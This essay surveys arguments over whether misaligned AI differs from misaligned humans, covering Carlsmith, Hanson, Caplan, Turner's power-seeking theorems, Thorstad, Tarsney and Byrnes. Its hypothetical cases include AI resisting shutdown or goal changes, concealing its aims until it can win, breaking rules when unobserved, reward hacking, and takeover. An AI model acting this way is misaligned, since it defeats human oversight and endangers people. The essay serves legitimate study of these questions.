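# Misaligned humans and misaligned AI: whether AI is a special risk, and what analogies with human power-seeking can show

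## The argument from human misalignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. Many people in the field worry about misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with human ones, and worry most about those capable enough to overcome human resistance. They think that in the worst case, such a system would take control of the world or kill everyone.

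A common response to concern about misaligned AI is that humans are misaligned too. People's aims conflict, and some people would do enormous harm if they could, yet humanity has survived murderers, swindlers and warlords throughout recorded history. On this view, misaligned AI may be a familiar kind of problem. The same comparison can also be a reason for alarm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect mismatched goals to put humans and human-level AI systems into strategic competition. They liken this to competition between humans with conflicting goals, and for that reason expect catastrophic violence.

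Laid out in steps, the reassuring version runs as follows.

1. People's aims conflict with the interests of humanity, and some people would do great harm if they could.
2. These conflicts have never ended in human extinction, or in one person or small group gaining irreversible control over everyone else.
3. An AI system whose aims conflict with the interests of humanity is the same kind of thing as a person with such aims.
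4. So misaligned AI is no special risk, and society can manage it as it manages misaligned people.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and premise 2 is a matter of record. Premise 3 is the problem, because "the same kind of thing" is vague. The conclusion follows only if an AI system resembles people in whatever respect explains why misaligned people have not ended the world. The standard reply is that no person has ever been vastly more capable than everyone else put together, whereas an AI system might be. This reply is consistent with premises 1 and 2, and it implies that premise 3 would fail even if the AI's aims were no worse than those of an ordinary bad person, because the AI would be far more powerful.

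### Power-seeking and takeover

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from interference, whether for their own sake or as a means to something else. A manager who volunteers for the budget committee to protect their own department is seeking power, though this is not necessarily sinister.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final aims have reason to seek the same means. For example, a novelist who wants two free years, a committed gambler and a woman who hopes to open an animal shelter will all want money, good health and freedom from interference.

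A takeover happens when one agent or small group gains control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. A close everyday analogy is a club treasurer who collects enough proxy votes to rewrite the rules so that no later meeting can remove him. The analogy is limited because the other members can resign and found another club, while people could not leave a world that had been taken over.

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a detailed case for worry on instrumental convergence. His hypothesis is that suitably strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reason to gain and keep power, since power helps them pursue their objectives. He then sets out six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

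- Developers will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand what power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway.
- Some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging effects (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
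- The power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He calls these numbers subjective and unstable.

Part of his report gives premise 3 some support. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive, and radioactive contamination spreads without trying to. But a power-seeking agent works against the people who want to stop it. In that respect a misaligned AI system would be more like a hostile person than a faulty machine, so it is reasonable to start with what is known about hostile people.

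*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* argues that an AI system trained only to imitate people could still surpass human abilities. Developers train such a system on almost all sources of written text, so it could plan using a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. It could also act faster, use more tools and copy itself. For some kinds of reasoning, a computer can search through options at a rate no human can match, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. So even if training gave an AI system exactly the mixture of motives found in people, the system might not have a person's limits.

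It is an open question whether the gap would amount to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that a takeover would be likely to succeed against everyone else's resistance. The best-known defenders of the reassuring argument think it would not, and more of their case depends on that judgement than first appears.

### What did anyone expect from their descendants?

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, defends premise 3 by asking what people expected from their human descendants, not by promising that AI systems will share today's values.

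*Overcoming Bias' AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 blog post, begins with three assumptions. Humans are culturally very plastic. Cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If all this is right, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours even without AI, and some of them may live alongside people alive today. The two groups would be in conflict, and the descendants would be stronger. People have always faced a slower version of this and have not thought it a reason to stop having children.

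Hanson compares that default future with "foom", in which a single AI system suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and, with greatly changed values, kills everyone. He finds three main differences. In foom, the AI would come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, though he doubts this matters much. The change would also be much faster, which he considers implausible. Finally, one dominant AI would be less likely than a whole world of successors to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans.

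Hanson concedes that speed and concentration of power, which his opponents fear, would both make the outcome worse. He disagrees with them about how likely foom is. In "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children" (*Quillette*, 2023), he argues that innovation consists mostly of many small gains, that growth has therefore been fairly steady, and that AI systems were at least decades away from replacing humans in most job tasks. If these forecasts turn out wrong, the factors he lists would make AI a special case.

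The same essay's argument from evolution is weaker. Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and he thinks that in humans most of this is now in culture. On this definition, AI systems that inherit human tendencies towards friendship, art, law and so on are literally our descendants, and natural selection does not favour hostility towards descendants. He compares such hostility to forbidding people to leave Earth because the people of space may one day outnumber and kill those who stayed, which he says treats one's own descendants as a rival tribe. But what natural selection favours doesn't settle what anyone has reason to want. A parent who learned that one child would kill the rest of the family could object without making any mistake about evolution.

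In a later essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's position as a charge of prejudice. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be likelier to murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to bring about a future with almost nothing of value in it. On this reading, Hanson denies both expectations and concludes that the extra fear must be partiality towards one's own group. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from "developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy" to "AIs will have values like ours", and takes too much for granted that law and social pressure will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. He also argues that if human values would drift, even without AI, until the future was worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has reason to worry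 about human descendants as well, but no reason to worry less about AI. Carlsmith finds that conclusion uncomfortable because it seems to license controlling future people, and he credits Hanson with exposing the discomfort.

People disagree about how far human values can drift. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI. Grace suggested that people's instrumental values change a great deal while a core, such as wanting to be happy, changes little. She thought an AI could have any values at all, whereas humans are particular biological creatures. Hanson answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. In the comments on the recording, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, one person lists children's laughter, music, spring sunshine and a good meal as things humans share across cultures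 and would not share with an alien optimiser. Another thinks value drift is a real problem that solving AI alignment would not fix and that AI would bring on much sooner.

In *Overcoming Bias' Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson says that people may have something to fear from robots, and that what matters most is for both sides to live intermingled under the same institutions. In *Overcoming Bias' Prefer Law to Values*, he applies this to the period when robots are "not vastly more capable than humans", when he says we would want them to be peaceful and law-abiding, as we would want immigrants to be. For the later period, when robots are vastly more capable, he compares choosing robots to choosing a country to retire to, in a passage that the *Foresight Institute's Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values* reproduces. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their hosts to respect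 their property. Hanson hopes the robots will use the same laws among themselves and towards us.

This hope requires a balance of power among the AIs, in which no agent can override all the others, so each must bargain, trade or obey rules. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought such a balance likely. The reader pointed out that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but don't because they don't think of themselves as a side. Another replied that unless many of the AIs were robustly aligned, the result might look much the same to humans whether or not the AIs united.

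### "Automatically nice"

Bryan Caplan, also an economist, reached a similar conclusion by a shorter route. In March 2016 he answered a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who had asked which of four statements he denied. In brief, they were these:

- Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
- An AI need not hate people to harm them. One that wants only to make paperclips would gain by acquiring resources, and by hiding its aims until it was almost sure to win.
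- AIs may gain in capability very quickly, or end up far more capable than people.
- Taken together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

Caplan accepted the second statement outright. He also accepted the first, that AIs are not automatically nice, but asked what creature, group or species is, and said that humanity certainly isn't. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a stronger first statement, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. More AI involvement made him slightly less worried, given the part that human error and passion have played in nuclear politics.

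This works as a reply to "AIs are not automatically nice, therefore panic", but it is weaker against the four statements together. One reader commented that Caplan, by accepting the second statement, had apparently accepted that dangerous AIs are easy to make by accident, in which case the danger doesn't depend on a malevolent government. In the same comments, Yudkowsky asked Caplan which of three things he believed: that a paperclip-maker smarter than us would not be dangerous, that such a system would not get much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one unintentionally.

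Caplan's post points to the second option. He rejected the statement about capability "at least in spirit", sided with Hanson on foom, and remarked that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. Without that scepticism, he would still agree that a paperclip-maker would conceal its aims until it could win, but he would have no argument that it couldn't win. The comparison with governments doesn't provide one, because governments have to contend with other governments. Another reader cited the older precedent of new human species displacing earlier ones, including Neanderthals. Premise 2 covers only conflicts within a single species whose members were never far apart in ability.

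### Anyone with godlike power, and anyone with an AI

Hanson and Caplan take human misalignment as a reason to worry less about AI, but others draw different conclusions from it.

One alternative is that any agent with godlike power is dangerous, whether human or AI. In an online thought experiment meant to support this view, the mind of the reader, Yudkowsky, or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is copied into a computer, where it can improve itself and think at enormous speed. The first question is whether its goals would come to damage humanity. If they would not, the next questions are what makes that person different and whether engineers could give the same thing to an AI. In a companion version, readers picture themselves with near-infinite power and then imagine being a random other person in that world. The proposer of that version would not want to be in that person's place.

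People who draw this conclusion accept premises 1 and 2 but explain them differently. They think the world has survived misaligned people because none of them had the means to wreck it. They see AI as special only because it is the most likely source of those means. One response to the thought experiment was that a sufficiently good person could be trusted, but that this helps engineers very little. Whatever makes that person good comes from somewhere in an upbringing and a very long evolutionary history, and nobody knows how to copy it.

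Others conclude instead that the danger lies with the people who command AI. They expect AI to be powerful and mostly obedient, and they fear what owners and governments will ask it to do. Caplan's un-nice governments fall under this concern, although he was not much alarmed by them. Technology has long been increasing the harm that a small group can do, with engineered pandemics as the usual example, and AI could increase it further. Some people therefore argue for building advanced AI, because an aligned system might protect everyone from such groups.

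These conclusions call for different precautions. If the danger is total power itself, giving that power to a kind person doesn't solve the problem. If the danger is the people in command, a perfectly obedient AI makes it worse. If the danger is the AI's own aims, obedience would solve most of the problem.

### Aligned with whom?

That last disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. An agent has *alignment with humanity* if pursuing its aims, even with great power, would leave people in general well off. It has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what a particular person or organisation wants. AI developers mostly aim at intent alignment, which is much narrower. For example, a tyrant's devoted bodyguard is fully intent-aligned with the tyrant but may be dangerous to everyone else.

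Christiano drew this distinction in his own answer to the thought experiment. He thought that what a human would do with a great deal of power is only tangentially related to intent alignment. It depends mostly on what that person would prefer in the new situation and whether they could behave sanely there. He likes to think he is a nice person whom the world should be unusually happy to empower, and he expects he would quickly give the power away. But he said he is not aligned with humanity, or with anything else except perhaps himself, in the sense in which he wants AI systems to be aligned with people.

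He also doubted that humanity has "the right type signature" for anything to be aligned with. In programming, a type signature specifies what kind of input a function accepts. Intent alignment requires a target that has intentions. A person has intentions and a company more or less does, but several billion people who disagree with one another do not obviously have a common set that an agent could try to carry out.

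The argument from human misalignment contains an equivocation between these two senses of "misaligned". If premise 1 is about alignment with humanity, it is close to certain, since nobody has been shown to meet that standard in full. But suppose researchers report a misaligned model, meaning that the model was not trying to do what its developers or users wanted. We can't conclude that this model is nothing new just because everyone is misaligned with humanity and the world has survived. A neighbour whom nobody should trust with absolute power may still be an honest bookkeeper, so the world's survival with such neighbours is little evidence about the risk from a bookkeeper who is secretly working for someone else.

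The same mistake also occurs in the other direction. Many reliable employees would not be safe in charge of everything, so when a developer shows that a model reliably does what users ask, an enthusiast is wrong to infer that the model would be safe in that role.

The argument becomes more modest if either sense of "misalignment" is used consistently. If it means not being fully aligned with humanity, then people and AI systems are probably both misaligned, and human history shows that such agents are tolerable as long as none is far stronger than the rest. If it means failing to do what somebody wants, then people are often misaligned with their employers and clients, and dismissal, lawsuits and prison limit the damage. In that case, the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that such measures would work on an AI. Carlsmith has also asked whether people's values, pushed to extremes,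 are similar enough for people to trust one another.

### When a comparison with people is evidence

The reasoning so far has been by analogy, from a known case (people, the *source*) to a less known one (AI, the *target*). Analogies are common in arguments about AI risk, but not everyone thinks they help. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection of them, refers readers to Matthew Barnett for the ways they mislead.

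Barnett argued in 2024 that most AI risk analogies establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, while giving the impression of a worked-out model. His main complaint is that people choose the analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when young but can maul you as an adult. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a carefully raised creature *could* turn on its keeper, but not that this is likely. He raised the same objection to comparing AI training with human evolution rather than with what a person learns in a lifetime.

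He accepts that analogies can explain an idea or convey a picture, but he considers them weak evidence unless someone collects all the relevant cases, favorable and unfavorable, and counts how often the outcome occurred. Critics replied that he had no better grounds for his own expectation that AI systems will arrive gradually and fit into society. He had called that expectation a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which one critic described as a more roundabout form of reasoning by analogy.

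Comparisons with people are especially easy to choose selectively, because history and private life offer so many kinds of people. A writer can pick a dictator to alarm readers or a conscientious relative to reassure them. But the comparisons can still be useful, because nobody has observed a vastly superhuman AI and expectations about one have to be based on something.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Analogy and Analogical Reasoning" distinguishes a heuristic role for analogies, in which they suggest lines of inquiry, from a justificatory role, in which they support a conclusion. That support can be strong. The equations for the flow of an ideal fluid have the same mathematical form as those for certain problems about twisting, so an engineer can use a fluid model to predict stresses in a planned structure. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, explained such cases by considering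 both the features shared by the source and target of the analogy and the causal relations among features within each. Shared features support carrying a conclusion from source to target only if they are the causally relevant ones. John Norton goes further and rejects any universal schema for analogies. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, reports Norton's view that a local fact "powers" each analogical inference. For the fluid model, that fact is the shared mathematics, but no one has found a similarly precise basis for analogies between people and AI.

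*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the bare form of an argument by analogy, where ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways":

B ⇒ C  
A ~ B  
∴ A ⇒ C

Its example is that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. AI and cigarettes differ in nearly every other way, which doesn't matter so long as the potential for harm is what justifies regulating cigarettes. From this and from Hesse's account one can take a working test: **an analogy supports a conclusion only if the factor that produced the outcome in the source is also present in the target.**

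Companies are a good test case for whether superhuman misaligned agents would be manageable. They are more capable than any individual and often pursue aims that their customers and neighbours dislike, yet they have not taken over the world. How much this shows about AI depends on what has kept companies in check. Carlsmith notes that human organisations remain constrained by human abilities and guided by human values, in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not be. An organisation also tends to be weak when it acts against an interest that all its members share, because it can act only through them. If reliance on people is what has kept companies in check, their record gives little reason to expect that an organisation with no people in it would be manageable.

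Analogies that make AI seem dangerous have to pass the same test. People who worry about AI often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore hesitate to build something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, calls this suggestive but far from airtight. He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI.

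The result of applying the test to the argument from human misalignment depends on why no one has ever taken over the world. Perhaps few people want to. An ordinary person given ten million dollars would probably put it into an index fund rather than risk it on a plan to acquire ten trillion. An AI that had learned its motives from people might share this lack of ambition, and premise 3 would then hold in the respect that matters. Or perhaps some people would gladly take over the world but have always lacked the ability, in which case their failure to do so is no evidence about how an agent with the ability would act. We cannot tell from history which explanation is right, because almost certainly no individual has ever had a workable plan for controlling everyone and turned it down.

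## Why people seek power, and why AI might

If few people want to take over the world, the reasons people want power may explain why. Some enjoy status or command for its own sake, presumably because that taste helped their ancestors succeed. Others work out that power would help with whatever else they care about. Many seek power out of habit, which they copied from the people around them or formed because pushing for more had worked before. A person usually has a mix of these motives. A minister who refuses to leave office may like the deference, believe that nobody else will finish her pension reform, and no longer know how to live any other way.

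AI systems would have a different mixture of reasons for seeking power. No AI system descends from animals that competed for rank and mates, so none has an evolved drive for dominance of its own. A person or a machine could work out that power is useful, since that requires only an aim and some ability to plan. Both can also learn habits. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could still pick up tastes that began with evolution.

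### Must a machine want to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting a human trait onto machines. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same objection in 2019. Humans are inclined to dominate one another because natural selection favoured an appetite for rank among animals that lived in groups, not because humans are clever. A machine that is good at solving problems need not have that appetite, and its builders have no obvious reason to add it.

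This is almost certainly right about evolved drives. Even among people, the desire for power is not very closely related to intelligence, and many brilliant mathematicians try hard to avoid chairing a department.

The standard reply is that instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008, could lead a machine to seek power without any such drive. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though it has no fear of death and no wish to be in charge. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists other proposed instrumental goals, including gaining resources, information and greater intelligence, and keeping one's present aims. Tarsney thinks that many if not all of these goals count as forms of power. The paperclip-maker in Yudkowsky's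 challenge to Caplan shows why a machine might want to keep its present aims. If someone changed it to want as few paperclips as possible, there would be fewer of them, so given its present aim it should resist the change.

The coffee robot has a reason to seek a little power, but the example doesn't show how strong that reason is. A waiter also has to stay alive to bring the coffee, so he looks before crossing the road, but he doesn't lock up his manager in case she sends him home. The robot's reason would lead to a takeover only if it were strong and nothing else the robot cared about outweighed it.

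### Why most goals favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated mathematically whether the worry that AI might seek power is only anthropomorphism, citing Pinker, Zador and LeCun for the view that it is. Their agents have no instincts. Each agent operates in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues wanted to know what optimal policies tend to have in common across different reward functions.

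They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power an agent has in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting position, which the agent did nothing to bring about, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So an agent's power is roughly how well it could do from s onward, averaged over the goals it might have.

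Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, in which the robot is shut off permanently. The right branch leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can choose one to stay in. The reward for each of the four end states is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On the left, the robot gets the only reward available, which averages 1/2. On the right, it can pick the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. These averages are also the robot's power after going left and after going right.

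The claim about "most goals" comes from a count. Suppose a goal gives the four end states the values 9, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the states. In 6 of them, the state in which the robot is off gets the 9, so the robot does best by going left. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 9, so the robot does best by going right. The counts are the same for any four different values. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a goal, shuffle which states get which rewards, and compare how many of the shuffled goals favour each branch.

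Their general theorem guarantees less than three to one. It applies when the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning a part that would match the smaller branch if we relabelled some of the states. Under some further conditions, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues also prove a related result for agents that care about average reward over the very long run, and apply it to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost on the left is about to catch the player, most reward functions favour going right, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. This is because a player who survives can still reach thousands of final states, while a dead player can reach only one.

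The proof answers the charge of projection well because it doesn't depend on human psychology. The tendency comes from the structure of the environment, where some positions leave more options open than others. People respond to the same fact, and their behavior can be explained without evolutionary psychology. For example, a student who doesn't yet know what she wants to do often picks the degree that keeps the most careers available.

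Turner and colleagues then conjecture, without proving it, that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

### From keeping options open to taking over

Critics of these theorems mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that they would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

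Thorstad uses himself to illustrate the gaps. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people would seek total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. His example shows that other motives can outweigh a good instrumental reason, but not that an AI would have the right kind of motives, which is what people who worry about AI doubt.

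Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to take over. An AI that was trying to take over would certainly resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but Thorstad observes that this is a consequence of the ambition, not a reason to expect it. Turner and colleagues' definition of power does little to help, because an agent that seeks power in their sense is putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

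One of Thorstad's objections applies the same theorem to a different set of states. It replaces the state in which the agent is off with "Dreamland", a large collection of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other branches offer, and by the theorem the agent's best choice under most goals is to go there. Perhaps AI systems would go, in which case engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or perhaps any sensible agent would notice that one sheep-counting state is much like another and treat Dreamland as a single option. Thorstad has more sympathy with this second answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive. In the example of the fork, the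 robot goes right three times in four only if the three rooms differ in some way that it might care about.

A more basic difficulty with counting goals is that an agent acts on the goal it has. A student who wants to be a cellist goes to a conservatory, even if most other ambitions would favour a general degree. The count predicts what an AI will do only if its training could about as easily have given it one of the shuffled goals. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. They also assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe and an exactly optimal policy, which real systems rarely achieve. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption with a theorem that extends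 the power-seeking result to slightly suboptimal policies.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that there are some convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that a superintelligent agent may well tend to favour keeping its options open, but that disempowering humans could remove some of those options, for example by leaving fewer other agents to deal with.

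Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea. He objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the situations an agent faces and about its goals, which they treat as a sum of rewards earned moment by moment. His version uses decision trees that end in final outcomes, which the agent may rank in any way. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the option whose results it values most on average.

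In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every prospect (probability distribution over outcomes) that the other allows, and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of prospects extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if the agent had more money or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger set and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results are elementary but still cover several familiar cases, including survival. A dead agent has only one prospect available, and a living agent could usually get the same prospect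 by doing nothing.

In real choices, one option rarely includes everything the other offers. Moving to Oslo for a job, for example, makes some things possible and rules out others. Counting options doesn't solve this. In one of Tarsney's examples, the branch with more options is no more likely to attract a random agent, because the additional options appeal only to agents that would have chosen that branch anyway. He proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of options and be something that agents with most goals would pursue. So we often can't use the general usefulness of power to predict what an agent will do unless we know something about its aims.

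Tarsney thinks the theory's predictions improve for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because near-total control would include almost everything the alternatives offer, leaving little need to compare them. The theory is therefore least informative about ordinary people and present-day AI systems, and most informative about an agent that could overpower everyone else. Even that agent would have to think the attempt worth the risk, and it might care about something that ruled the attempt out.

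### Means that become ends

An AI could also come to seek power without first reasoning that power would be useful. People who want money for some purpose often end up wanting it for its own sake, and training can produce something similar in a machine. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head. If developers trained a much more capable system on many tasks that rewarded gaining resources or influence, it might come to value them in the same way.

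Thorstad doubts that such examples justify much alarm. The agents were very simple, and he expects systems with broad training to make fewer mistakes of this kind, as people do. He adds that an AI that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned with human interests but harmless. In his view, a dangerous AI would have to care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about another goal that nothing else mattered to it.

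Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about a scenario of Russell's in which a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours in order to run its trials. The model refused to consider it and explained that it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is decent evidence against an older fear, that a machine would take its instructions literally because it did not understand what people meant by them. But it is poor evidence about motives, because a system that wanted power would have every reason to give the same answer. As Thorstad recognises, such a system would hardly tell us its plans. Models' behaviour in tests is more informative than their statements about what they would do.

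### Byrnes's ruthless superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn roughly as brains do, thinks there is good reason to expect misalignment on a dangerous scale. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) predicts that unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it, artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever it stood to gain, with complete indifference to whether anyone lived or died. He agrees that this is a strange and specific prediction.

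Byrnes's argument starts from what a superintelligence could do, such as founding companies and running them for years, or inventing whole new sciences. An AI could never hit upon the actions these require by chance, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how it would find them work in practice. Either it imitates what skilled people do, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that would fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism.

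Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, mostly produces consequentialism, and Byrnes thinks that ruthlessness comes with it. If programmers gave such a system the innocent aim of making someone happy, it would turn this into maximising the probability that the person is happy, and might end up drugging them. Similarly, trying to teach it that lying is bad would teach it that "it's bad to get caught lying".

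The obvious objection is that ordinary people and today's language models are intelligent but are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes accepts both observations but thinks neither tells us much about superintelligence.

He says that language models get almost all their abilities by imitating human writing, and that because people are not ruthless, the models aren't either. But he thinks imitation can never take a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then checking whether they had developed new sciences and technologies, as humans have since the Stone Age. He believes the models of early 2026 could not do it. Any system that could would have to use results to decide which of its new ideas to keep. Over the centuries, he argues, what it learned from results would far outweigh what it had learned from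 people. He concludes that language models will either stay safe and never become superintelligent, or become superintelligent because somebody makes them consequentialists.

People are a harder case for Byrnes, because they did invent all those sciences, and by his own account they did it through consequentialism. His answer is that evolution specifically gave humans social instincts. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) had already described the instinct he thinks matters most here, which he calls Approval Reward. When we deal with someone who is paying attention to us, it feels good if they are pleased and bad if they aren't. The feeling then spreads to imagined audiences, so people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. He thinks it even explains much of what looks like long-term planning. Someone who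 saves for three months to buy a car feels rewarded long before she gets it, because she is already pleased with herself this week and has probably told her friends about the plan.

Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would give an AI this motive. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would come to want to be seen following them, and would break them whenever it was sure nobody could see. Programmers could try to build in something like Approval Reward, but he says nobody knows how.

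On this account, evolved drives have both good and bad effects. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward also makes people seek status. He told a reader that people seek prestige mainly because of Approval Reward, and dominance mainly because of a separate drive, which he has thought about less and which may be strong in some sociopaths. Pinker, Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that a machine would not inherit the drive to dominate. Byrnes also expects a machine trained by reinforcement learning to lack human drives, but this alarms him, because the machine would lack Approval Reward too and would still have the coffee robot's reasons for seeking power.

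Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a few hypothesised groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and says the details are not settled. His estimate that about 99 per cent of people are inwardly motivated to follow and enforce norms is a guess. The broader claim, that most people care about others even when they have nothing to gain, needs less support. He imagines an elderly woman snowed in with her dying daughter, where nobody will ever know what she does, and predicts that more than 90 per cent of people in her place would comfort the daughter. One reader objected that parents are a special case, and that many people choose not to care for their own parents.

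Byrnes concedes that there is probably a way to make a powerful consequentialist that isn't ruthless, because he considers people "highly suggestive" evidence of this, though not proof. He is mostly pessimistic about whether anyone will find the method in time.

### What imitation passes on

The claim that readers of Byrnes's post attacked most was that learning from results would erase whatever a model had learned from people. Developers already train language models on human writing first and then apply reinforcement learning. One reader suggested that the outcome might be a consequentialist with human-like goals, since its training would have begun with imitating humans. Another was moderately optimistic that developers could train a good character into a model and keep reinforcing it while the model went on learning. This reader argued that people interpret new experiences through values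 they already hold, which often strengthens those values, and that an AI might do the same. The reader thought it more than 50 per cent likely that this would produce "nice AIs", but was more nervous about whether it would hold for superintelligence.

Byrnes replied that open-ended learning needs some measure of success to keep it on course, and that a system which learned from that measure for long enough would come to pursue it ruthlessly. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has run anything like the sealed box. Byrnes's view that language models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation is also disputed. The same reader who raised human-like goals pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, which makes this less safe to assume. If the abilities do come partly from reinforcement learning, the models' failure to become ruthless is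 already some evidence against Byrnes's position. A stronger test would be to train a system by reinforcement from a random starting point, with no human data. Byrnes has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company did this and the result was not psychopathic.

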